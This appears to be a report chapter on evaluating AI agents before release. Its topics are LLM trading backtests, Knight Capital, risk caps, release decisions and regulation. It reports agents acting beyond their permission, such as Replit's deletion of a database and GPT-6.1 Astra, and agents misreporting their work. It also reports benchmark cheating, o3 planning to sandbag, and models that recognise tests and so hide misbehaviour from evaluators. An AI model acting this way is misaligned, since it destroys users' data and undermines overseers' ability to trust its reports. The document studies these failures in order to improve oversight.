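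In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much backtests might overstate a trading agent's performance when they cover a period in the model's training data. They ran five published agents on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, and compared half a year of trading in 2021 with half a year in 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024 and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

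Two further tests suggest that memory was part of the reason. Li and colleagues altered the information given to the agents, for instance by removing important news or replacing real prices with random ones. The agents still made the same prediction 69% to 82% of the time. The researchers also asked three language models 2,000 questions about market history, and average accuracy ranged from 85% on prices to 93% on the effects of events.

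However, *Profit Mirage* overstates the drop in claiming that returns fall to "a statistical zero", since 28% to 50% of the earlier return remained. A comparison of only two periods is also weak evidence. The market may have differed between them in ways that the overall rise doesn't show, and if the designers had tuned the agents on older prices, ordinary overfitting would cause a similar drop.

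*TradingMoE* (2026) found only a limited effect from leakage. It tested a trading system on cryptocurrency prices from 2025, first with a model released in September 2024, which couldn't have seen them, and then with one released in March 2026, which did only modestly better. Both models were small, though, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* cites research in which leakage grew with model size, so the two findings may be compatible.

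*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) masks the market data in its benchmark to keep models from relying on what they remember. The paper notes that testing each model only on dates after its training ended would leave a shorter period with every new release, and that models with different cutoffs couldn't share the same test window. Telling a model to ignore what it remembers doesn't work, according to a study the paper cites. In the benchmark's tests, masking changed how the agents traded as well as how much they earned.

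*The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) warns that even a sound statistical forecast can pick up leakage if a language model then interprets or judges it. The paper adds that a model can give different answers to identical requests, so a firm that repeats a backtest may not get the same trades.

### Live trials in 2025 and 2026

Trading at live prices removes the leakage, because a model's training data can't describe prices that don't exist yet. The research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena, which began on 18 October 2025. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) followed five models trading shares and cryptocurrencies with simulated money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on ten models trading mainly currencies, each starting with $100,000.

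| Trial | Length | Highest return | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | Qwen3 Max, +22% | GPT-5, −59% |
| LiveMACE, agents with trading rules | 30 days | DeepSeek-V3.2, +5.8% | Grok 4.20, +3.1% |
| HKU | Six weeks | Qwen, +9.9% | DeepSeek V3.2, −15.1% |

The Alpha Arena figures come from final balances that Nof1's founder posted, as reported in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. HKU's announcement is also inconsistent about its winner, since one passage gives Kimi K2.5 the best return.

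HKU began its trial in April 2026, and LiveMACE ran from 13 April to 13 May, so the two probably overlapped. DeepSeek V3.2 came last in one and first in the other, but the markets, software and instructions differed, so neither result should be attributed to the model alone. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, Nof1's account of its contest, reports that small changes to a prompt affected the results.

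Rankings also changed within a single trial. After nine days of Alpha Arena, DeepSeek had turned its $10,000 into $22,031, according to ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition*. It finished with $10,489. ForkLog (2025) reported that a different model, Grok 4.20, won the next contest with an average gain of 12% in two weeks. In each LiveMACE set-up, pairs of models swapped places on cumulative return 19 to 29 times.

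Trading costs can determine which model wins such contests. In HKU's trial, three models made more than 1,000 trades each, while Grok made about 200. If every trade cost 0.01% of the starting capital, 1,000 trades would use up 10% of it, as much as the best model earned. Simulated trading can understate costs, because a simulated order doesn't push up the price the trader pays.

HKU Business School and *LiveTradeBench* (2025) both conclude that language models' scores on ordinary tests don't match their trading results. That may be right, but a few weeks of returns are so noisy that rankings by test score and by trading return would probably disagree even if reasoning ability did help with trading. After six weeks, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 2.9. A trader with a true ratio of 1, twice that of the stock market, would typically need nearly four years of returns to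 show with 95% confidence that the ratio wasn't zero.

Part of an agent's profit may not come from skill. If the market rises by 5%, an agent that buys a broad mix of shares and holds them will gain about 5%. *From Knowing to Doing* therefore calls for separating an agent's return into the parts due to the market, a general style of investing, and the agent's choice of particular shares.

Live profit is even weaker evidence about rare losses. Suppose a strategy gains 0.1% on an ordinary day but has a one in 500 chance each day of losing half its money. On average it earns nothing. It has a 94% chance of getting through 30 trading days without a large loss, with a profit of about 3%, but a 64% chance of at least one such loss over two years. After 30 good days, its measured Sharpe ratio would be enormous, because its returns would hardly vary. The deflated ratio couldn't correct for this,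 because the data wouldn't yet include the loss that makes the returns lopsided. By the 3/*n* rule, 30 days without a large loss are compatible with a daily chance of nearly 10% that one occurs.

Higher returns may come with larger losses. When Zhao and colleagues replaced single agents with teams, returns rose by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points for three of the four models, but all four had larger drops from their peak balance.

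### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it more than $460 million in under an hour. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

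The program at fault was a router, which takes a customer's order and splits it into smaller ones for the exchanges. The error built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer had received all the shares ordered. Nobody retested Power Peg.
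3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a flag, a yes/no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.
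5. After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter.
6. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven good servers. The flag then switched on Power Peg there too.

While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight's router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. This also affected other traders, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading in them.

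Testing whether the orders were good investments could not have revealed this error. The customers' orders were ordinary, and the new code worked on every server that had it. A backtest would have simulated the intended program, but the eighth server was running a different one. This violates the second transfer assumption, that the tested system is the one in use.

Knight lacked simple controls, such as a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff had to notice a breach on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

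A connected limit might have made this a minor incident. Knight built up positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second, so it would have reached a $2 million limit in under a second. The final loss was about 7% of the positions, and a similar loss on $2 million would have been around $140,000. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of perhaps $7 million.

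### What regulators require instead of proof of performance

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent such accidents in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to the markets to have controls that block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

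Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate five months before the accident. It stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that he didn't notice. The review behind the certificate was a more serious problem, because staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, after staff left test data in a live system, and it fixed that fault without looking for similar ones. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the accident had cost.

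The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, covers more of a program's life cycle.

| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch or a substantial update | Use a defined method to test that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading |
| Before connecting to an exchange | Run conformance tests, which check that the program communicates correctly with the exchange's systems |
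| At launch | Deploy it in a controlled way, with preset limits on its orders, its positions, and the number of products and exchanges it trades |
| In use | Check orders before sending them, and monitor trading with real-time alerts |
| In an emergency | Use a kill function, which cancels any or all of its unexecuted orders at once |
| Every year | Assess and validate its own systems, including a stress test at twice the busiest volumes of the past six months |

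Britain has kept these requirements since leaving the EU, and they appear in FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017).

None of these rules requires a firm to show that its strategy makes money. That is reasonable, because a poor strategy mostly harms the people who chose to invest in it, while a runaway program also harms other traders.

ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes the kill function as the ability to pull outstanding orders from any or all exchanges. The function can't reverse completed trades, and Knight had 4 million of them by the end. Cancelling old orders also achieves little while the program keeps sending new ones. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to identify which algorithm sent each order, something Knight's staff couldn't quickly do.

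Neither set of rules was written with language models in mind. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that covers testing, governance, pre-trade controls and outsourced systems, and briefly discusses AI. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment.

ESMA interprets the EU's algorithmic trading rules broadly. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, such as its price or size, even when a person takes part in the decision. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades is exempt. A language model that suggests how many shares to buy could therefore bring a firm within the rules even if an employee places the order.

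### Capping the loss

A limit on exposure works because it doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do. If a firm can never hold more than *C* in shares, and their price falls by at most a fraction *m* before it can sell them, then

loss ≤ *C* × *m*.

With a cap of $10 million and a fall of 20%, the firm loses at most $2 million, whether the cause is a bad strategy, a forgotten function or a model that misreads the news. Even a high Sharpe ratio can't provide such a bound, but it can help a firm decide which strategies should get a larger cap. A new program could start with a $100,000 cap and get a larger one as its record grows.

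Trading limits must be enforced by software separate from the trading program. Zhao and colleagues instructed their language-model traders to follow written limits, but the models passed only 61% to 89% of the checks on hard limits. Profits did not reflect how well the models complied. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both gained about 5.7%, although GPT-5.4 passed 68% of the checks and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 88%. The models often broke the cap on holdings of a single asset because they added up their existing holdings, new orders and price changes incorrectly. Ordinary software can do this calculation reliably and reject any order that would exceed the cap.

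That software needs the right inputs. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, so a trading group could be within its limit even when those orders were about to push it over. The bound also depends on *m*, which is a forecast. A share can lose most of its value overnight, when nobody can sell it. If a trader sells a share without owning it, the possible loss has no fixed maximum, because the price can keep rising.

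A program can also do damage while staying within its limits. One that loses $10,000 a day never breaches a daily loss limit of $20,000, but it loses about $2.5 million in a year, so the firm also needs a cumulative limit. Stopping a program can be risky too. If it has bought shares and is about to make a second trade to offset the risk, halting it between the two trades leaves the firm exposed, just as cutting the power can make a humanoid robot fall.

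Other irreversible actions are harder to cap this way. Money is divisible, so a firm can choose a loss it could survive. The forestry authority could similarly let its machine fell only ten trees a day until a forester inspects the stumps, which caps the daily damage at ten healthy trees. But a limit of one missile doesn't make the harm tolerable if the missile hits a school.

Caps on individual firms are weakest when many firms act alike. Suppose 50 firms each have a cap of $100 million and use similar language models that read the same alarming headline. They could try to sell $5 billion of the same shares within minutes, with every firm inside its own cap. The falling price would push other firms past their loss limits and force them to sell too, so those limits could make the fall worse. In August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds lost heavily within days, probably because they held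 similar shares and one fund's sales drove down the value of the others' holdings.

A live trial with $10,000 can't show what happens when many firms run the same model and sell at once, because one small account hardly moves the price. Firms' own stress tests can't show it either, since they don't include rivals running the same model. Exchanges provide some protection with circuit breakers, which pause trading for everyone after a large price move. These give people time to think, but they don't remove the positions that everybody wants to sell. A supervisor with data from all the firms could ask for lower caps when too many of them hold the same shares. No firm can judge this alone, because it can't see what the others hold.

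## Software agents and the decision to release a model

A trading firm can limit how much money a faulty program may lose, but a company that lets a software agent work on its customer records can't limit its losses in the same way, because one command can delete all of them. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how a language model's mistakes become more serious when it gets tools. A reader can ignore a wrong sentence from a model that only writes text, but if the model can also run commands, a small misreading may change data, alter permissions or start a process that nobody can reverse.

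In July 2025, a software agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it with Replit's ordinary rollback function. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

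The agent acted without permission and then misinformed Lemkin about the result. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data for good. OpenAI gave much the same two reasons when it cancelled the release of a model fourteen months later.

### From test results to a release

OpenAI's preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, show the steps a developer goes through:

1. It tests what the model is able to do. In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.
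2. It tests how the model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among much else, whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its programming work. Two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, also tested it.
3. It simulates ordinary use. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company and counted signs of serious misbehaviour. Astra received about half as many flags as the earlier model Sol.
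4. It decides who gets access, and with what safeguards. Businesses got Astra first, as Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported, so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first.

In the first step, failing to rule out that the model was dangerous was enough to trigger more caution. The museum reasoned the same way when it refused both robots. OpenAI publishes thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't seem to have a public threshold for how often a model may exceed its instructions.

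### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It was designed to handle more complex jobs without human help, in ChatGPT and in the programming tool Codex. On 28 September the company confirmed that it had cancelled the release.

*OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the decision. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work. It had improved on "laziness", which means stopping before a job is done.

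Other details come only from the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, which Mint relays in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. According to that account, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had and hadn't done. The Journal also reported more deception than in the previous model. These accounts don't include the failure rate, the number of test runs or the threshold the model missed, so an outsider can't tell whether it failed narrowly or badly.

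Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain told the Journal it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A benchmark that counts only finished tasks can hide this problem. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, and 20 of them require a permission it doesn't have. A cautious version stops and asks in all 20 cases, so it finishes 80 tasks. A persistent version goes ahead without permission in 15 of the 20 and finishes 95. The persistent version would score 15 points higher, entirely because of its unauthorised actions.

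OpenAI needed no one else's approval to release the model or hold it back. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for its decision but argues that no private company should have this responsibility. A developer earns more if it has the best model on the market, some users were already promising to switch to a rival, and competitors might not be as careful. On the other hand, OpenAI had the test records and acted against its commercial interest on the eve of its annual developer conference. The decision was probably right, but nobody outside the company can check it against a stated limit.

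OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after dropping its predecessor, GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026) reports from the system card that, in early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model released with it omitted obstacles they had met from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They were also worse at resisting attempts to bypass their rules. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what the models refuse and said it was investigating the omissions. Poor reporting to the user was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 missed or OpenAI weighed the same fault differently.

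A release decision also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does during development. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model went beyond its network limits during training. Mint reports that a monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Knight Capital's router caused its damage in less than a third of that time. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone reacting quickly.

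### One model, several scores

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, expresses its results as a time horizon. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Counting the cheating as failure gave 11.3 hours, counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and a treatment in between gave 71 hours. METR didn't regard the figures as robust.

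The highest estimate is over twenty times the lowest, and the right one depends on the decision, so a single headline figure would mislead some readers. A company that wants honest work done should use the low estimate, because a task completed by cheating is worthless to it, while the high estimate is better for judging how much a model could achieve by ignoring the rules.

The harness can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it in the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra* reported both scores, while OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises the higher one. Both scores can be accurate because each describes the model combined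 with particular software. A customer who builds an agent with different software can't assume it will match either score, by the second transfer assumption.

Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. With the simulated customers, agents did worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than they did with real people.

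Some differences result from errors. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On 22 September, nineteen days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected the model's published scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

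### When the test itself is faulty

SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs automated tests on the model's fix. AI developers have long used it to advertise their models' programming ability. OpenAI's 2026 audits of two SWE-bench sets are evidence that such a benchmark can itself be wrong.

OpenAI examined 138 problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had flawed checks that rejected correct repairs. A programmer who repaired everything correctly could therefore lose up to 16 points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and a model that remembered the published repairs would lose none of those points. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore mean that a model remembers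 more of the published repairs.

A repair can pass SWE-bench's checks and still not be usable. Kirgis and colleagues cite research in which a project's maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed.

Customer service benchmarks can both overstate and understate what agents can do. *Measurement Without Validity* reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks in one benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of agents on τ-Bench Airline, where the agent handles simulated passengers' requests. They found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how well leading agents could pass the same task five times out of five. They also found failures that the scores had not revealed and that would probably be catastrophic with real customers.

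### When a model can tell that it is being tested

The fifth transfer assumption requires that behaviour doesn't change because of the test. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Otherwise it takes a forbidden action at a rate *b*, as it would in real use. The testers will then measure

observed rate = (1 − *r*) × *b*.

If the model recognises 90% of the tests and misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, the testers will see a rate of 0.1%. As with the museum's robots, more tests of the same kind won't correct this, and neither will the 3/*n* rule. After 3,000 clean tests, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the observed rate. The limit on *b* is ten times higher, at 1%, and could be higher still because nobody knows *r* exactly.

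OpenAI's own tests suggest that *r* is rising. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of recognising when it was being evaluated. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals this. Kirgis and colleagues quote OpenAI's older o3 model planning to answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. In another run, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as that of a model that never considered it.

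Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate, because a model may do things there that it would avoid if it thought they were real. This makes AISI's report of September 2026 harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra took out-of-scope action in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Jackson notes that the model often seemed aware of the simulation. The head of AISI's alignment red team replied that the model's reasoning was uncertain, and that it also acted against targets it had described as real. That reply seems persuasive, but it doesn't show how much awareness of the simulation changed the rate.

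AISI also ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, unlike in the public version. The result therefore shows what could happen if the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how often the public version exceeds its limits. By contrast, OpenAI's simulation of internal programming tasks favoured Astra, which received only half as many serious flags as Sol. The two results are compatible because routine programming and simulated cyber work are different tasks. Whether Astra is safer than its predecessor depends on what it is used for.

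### Counting what nobody can undo

Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the full log of each run, including the instructions the agent received, every action it took and how the grader judged the result. An agent that fails a task because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that fails because it deleted a whole branch of a project's code. Logs have also shown agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount.

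Nobody can read 54,000 logs closely, so software has to search them first. For a rare event such as deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise setting the search to miss as little as possible, because a person can quickly dismiss the false alarms. They don't claim that logs are enough by themselves. A log can't show, for instance, what an agent would have done with real customers.

A developer could then report unauthorised and unrecoverable actions separately from the score. Here are two invented agents.

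| In 1,000 test tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 950 | 950 |
| Unauthorised actions | 40 | 4 |
| Unauthorised actions that nobody could reverse | 0 | 3 |

Agent A often saves files in the wrong folder. Agent B rarely takes an unauthorised action, but when it does, it usually destroys something. A is probably the safer choice for live data, even though the two have the same score and B looks ten times better on unauthorised actions. But 1,000 tasks aren't quite enough to be sure, because A's true rate of unrecoverable actions could be as high as 0.3% and B's could be as low as 0.06%.

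To count unauthorised actions, the developer first has to define what the agent may do. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of actions an agent may take without asking. An action *a* belongs in it only if

P(right task, sound evidence, permitted method and proper authority) ≥ α(*R*).

*R* is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as *R* rises. A company might require 90% confidence for drafting an email and 99.99% for deleting a customer's account. In their example of an agent that rebooks a business trip, the agent may reserve a cheap domestic fare, because it can cancel the reservation, but it must ask before changing an international itinerary. They also point out that two permitted actions can be forbidden in combination, such as drafting a payment and then approving it. An evaluator who checks each action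 separately would miss the forbidden combination.

The proposal is conceptual, and Armesto and Kolb haven't tested it on a deployed system. The probabilities are the hardest part to justify, because supporting a figure of 99.99% would take about 30,000 correct decisions in a row. Kasneci and Kasneci would therefore keep the decision to authorise an action outside the model. Low-risk actions could run automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones an independent check.

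### Testing the rollback

Whether an action can be undone depends on the system around the agent as well as on the command. A deleted database, for example, can be restored only if there is a working backup. A developer or customer can test recovery by letting the agent make its changes on a copy of the system, restoring the earlier state, checking the result against the original and recording how long the restoration took. One successful test proves little, and restoring a database doesn't recall emails or payments that the agent sent in the meantime.

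The company can multiply the rate of wrongful deletions by the rate of failed restorations only if restoration is as reliable after the agent's mistakes as it was in the drills. If an agent wrongly deletes data in one task in 1,000 and restoration fails one time in 100, the calculation gives one permanent loss in 100,000 tasks. Reynolds warns about joining results in this way. Restoration may be less reliable after the agent's mistakes, because an agent with permission to delete the data may also have permission to delete the backup.

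### Whether the graders agree

Somebody also has to judge which actions were unauthorised, and two graders may disagree. Suppose each of them marks 5 of 100 runs as unauthorised, but they have only one of those runs in common. They agree on 92 runs out of 100, which sounds good. But two graders who each picked five runs at random would agree on about 90.5. The usual correction for chance is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

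which gives (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. Even if the graders had agreed on four of their five runs, they would have reached only 0.79.

*Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 of them reported no measure of agreement between graders. The sample wasn't random, and the 0.80 threshold is a proposal, not an established standard. Low agreement is a good reason not to base a release on the graders' count, though high agreement doesn't prove the count is right, since graders may make the same mistakes.

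### What a staged release can add

Developers argue that some evidence comes only from real use. Customers run old software, give vague instructions and combine tools in ways no tester would think of. Real use also avoids the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. A small first release lets the developer observe the model in these conditions while few people are exposed, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tool use, which it says takes significant computing power.

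The argument for releasing a model early and learning from its use is strong when mistakes are reversible. If an agent mislabels support tickets for a thousand early customers, they can correct the labels, and the developer learns something that the benchmark didn't show. When the harm is irreversible, the developer still learns from it, but the first customers can't undo it.

A first stage without incidents may also be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose early customers give an agent 100,000 tasks and it causes no unrecoverable losses. The true rate of such losses could still be 3 in 100,000, which would mean up to 30 a day if the full release brings a million tasks a day.

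A developer can reduce this problem by expanding the agent's permissions more slowly than its customer base. The agent could start by reading data and proposing changes, as the paint machine marked trees before anyone let it cut them. It could then make changes that customers have shown they can roll back. Permission to send large payments or delete the only copy of something would come last, and for some customers it might never be worth granting.

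## Laws and proposals that turn evidence into a licence

OpenAI needed no permission to release or shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company needs none to let a software agent pay its bills. Several laws and academic proposals would require evidence first, but they differ in who judges it. A rule works as a licence if somebody other than the applicant must approve the system before it goes into use, as California's regulators must for driverless cars. Many rules that sound like licensing are only duties to test, document or report, and the developer still makes the decision.

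### The EU's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone programs for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education, migration and biometric identification. Others are parts of products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks.

The testing duty resembles the sixth transfer assumption, that somebody has compared the errors with a stated limit. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" and then test the system against them before release. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, reduce risks through the design where feasible, and repeat these steps throughout the system's life. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable".

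That wording leaves out who judges, and the article contains no figures. A company selling recruitment software could set its maximum error rate at 2% or 10%, as long as it can defend the choice as appropriate to the purpose. The European Commission's *Article 15* likewise requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but sets no minimum. Under the article, the Commission is also to encourage the development of benchmarks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*. But a buyer who reads "94% accurate" in the instructions still has to work out whether its own job applicants resemble those in the test.

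Most providers of stand-alone systems also mark their own work. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them the European Commission's *Article 43* has the provider assess the system without any outside body. The provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documents, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out. The eighth area is biometrics, where the provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality system and the documents. AI inside a regulated product goes through the product's existing procedure, which may or may not involve an outsider. (The Commission's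 online edition of Article 43 doesn't yet include amendments made in 2026, so some details may have changed.)

The Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European equivalent of Maven would therefore be exempt, although the same vision software could be high-risk if a border force used it.

The civilian duties haven't started either. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

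### What the Illinois audit certifies

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report before it deploys a new or substantially modified model. From 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must also hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York do not require these audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

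The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. For example, if a framework promises to hold back any model that completes more than 20% of a set of dangerous laboratory tasks, the auditor can confirm that the developer ran the test and released the model after it scored 15%. This is useful because outsiders often can't confirm even that much. But the audit doesn't certify that 20% was the right limit or that the tasks resemble real laboratory work, and it may take place months after the release.

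MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the law also concentrates on extreme harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It probably wouldn't cover an agent that wipes one customer's database. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest developer that needs an audit.

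| Rule | Who judges the evidence | Is it a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, seven of the eight stand-alone areas | The provider | No |
| EU, biometrics without full use of official standards | A notified body, before sale | In effect, yes |
| EU, AI inside regulated products | Depends on the law for that product | Sometimes |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer before release, and an auditor once a year | No |

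Neither law would require anyone to approve an agent that pays a company's invoices. Paying invoices isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and SB 315 regulates the model's developer, not the company that gives the agent access to a bank account.

### R-BED's route from test to permission

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), short for Risk-Based Evaluability Design, proposes a procedure for decisions like this one. It assesses the whole configured system, including the model's prompts, tools, permissions and safeguards, and keeps three separate records. The test result contains the counts and confidence intervals. The evidence assessment gives the status of each claim and the reasons for it. The deployment decision records what the system may do and who authorised it. Keeping these records separate prevents a company from treating a passed test as permission.

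Every claim has one of four statuses:

- **Supported:** the evidence is good enough, but only for the versions, conditions and period tested. A claim about a rate also needs an upper confidence limit within a threshold that the company set before the test.
- **Refuted:** the evidence shows a violation.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence is too thin or too weak to decide, which doesn't mean that the system is safe.
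- **Not applicable:** somebody has written down a reason that others can review.

The evidence also has an independence level, based on who produced it: the team that builds or runs the system (I0), a separate team in the same reporting line (I1), a department with its own reporting line (I2), or an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome (I3).

The decision can be to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop. Eight rules apply to the first two:

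1. A named person authorises the system, with a date and an expiry.
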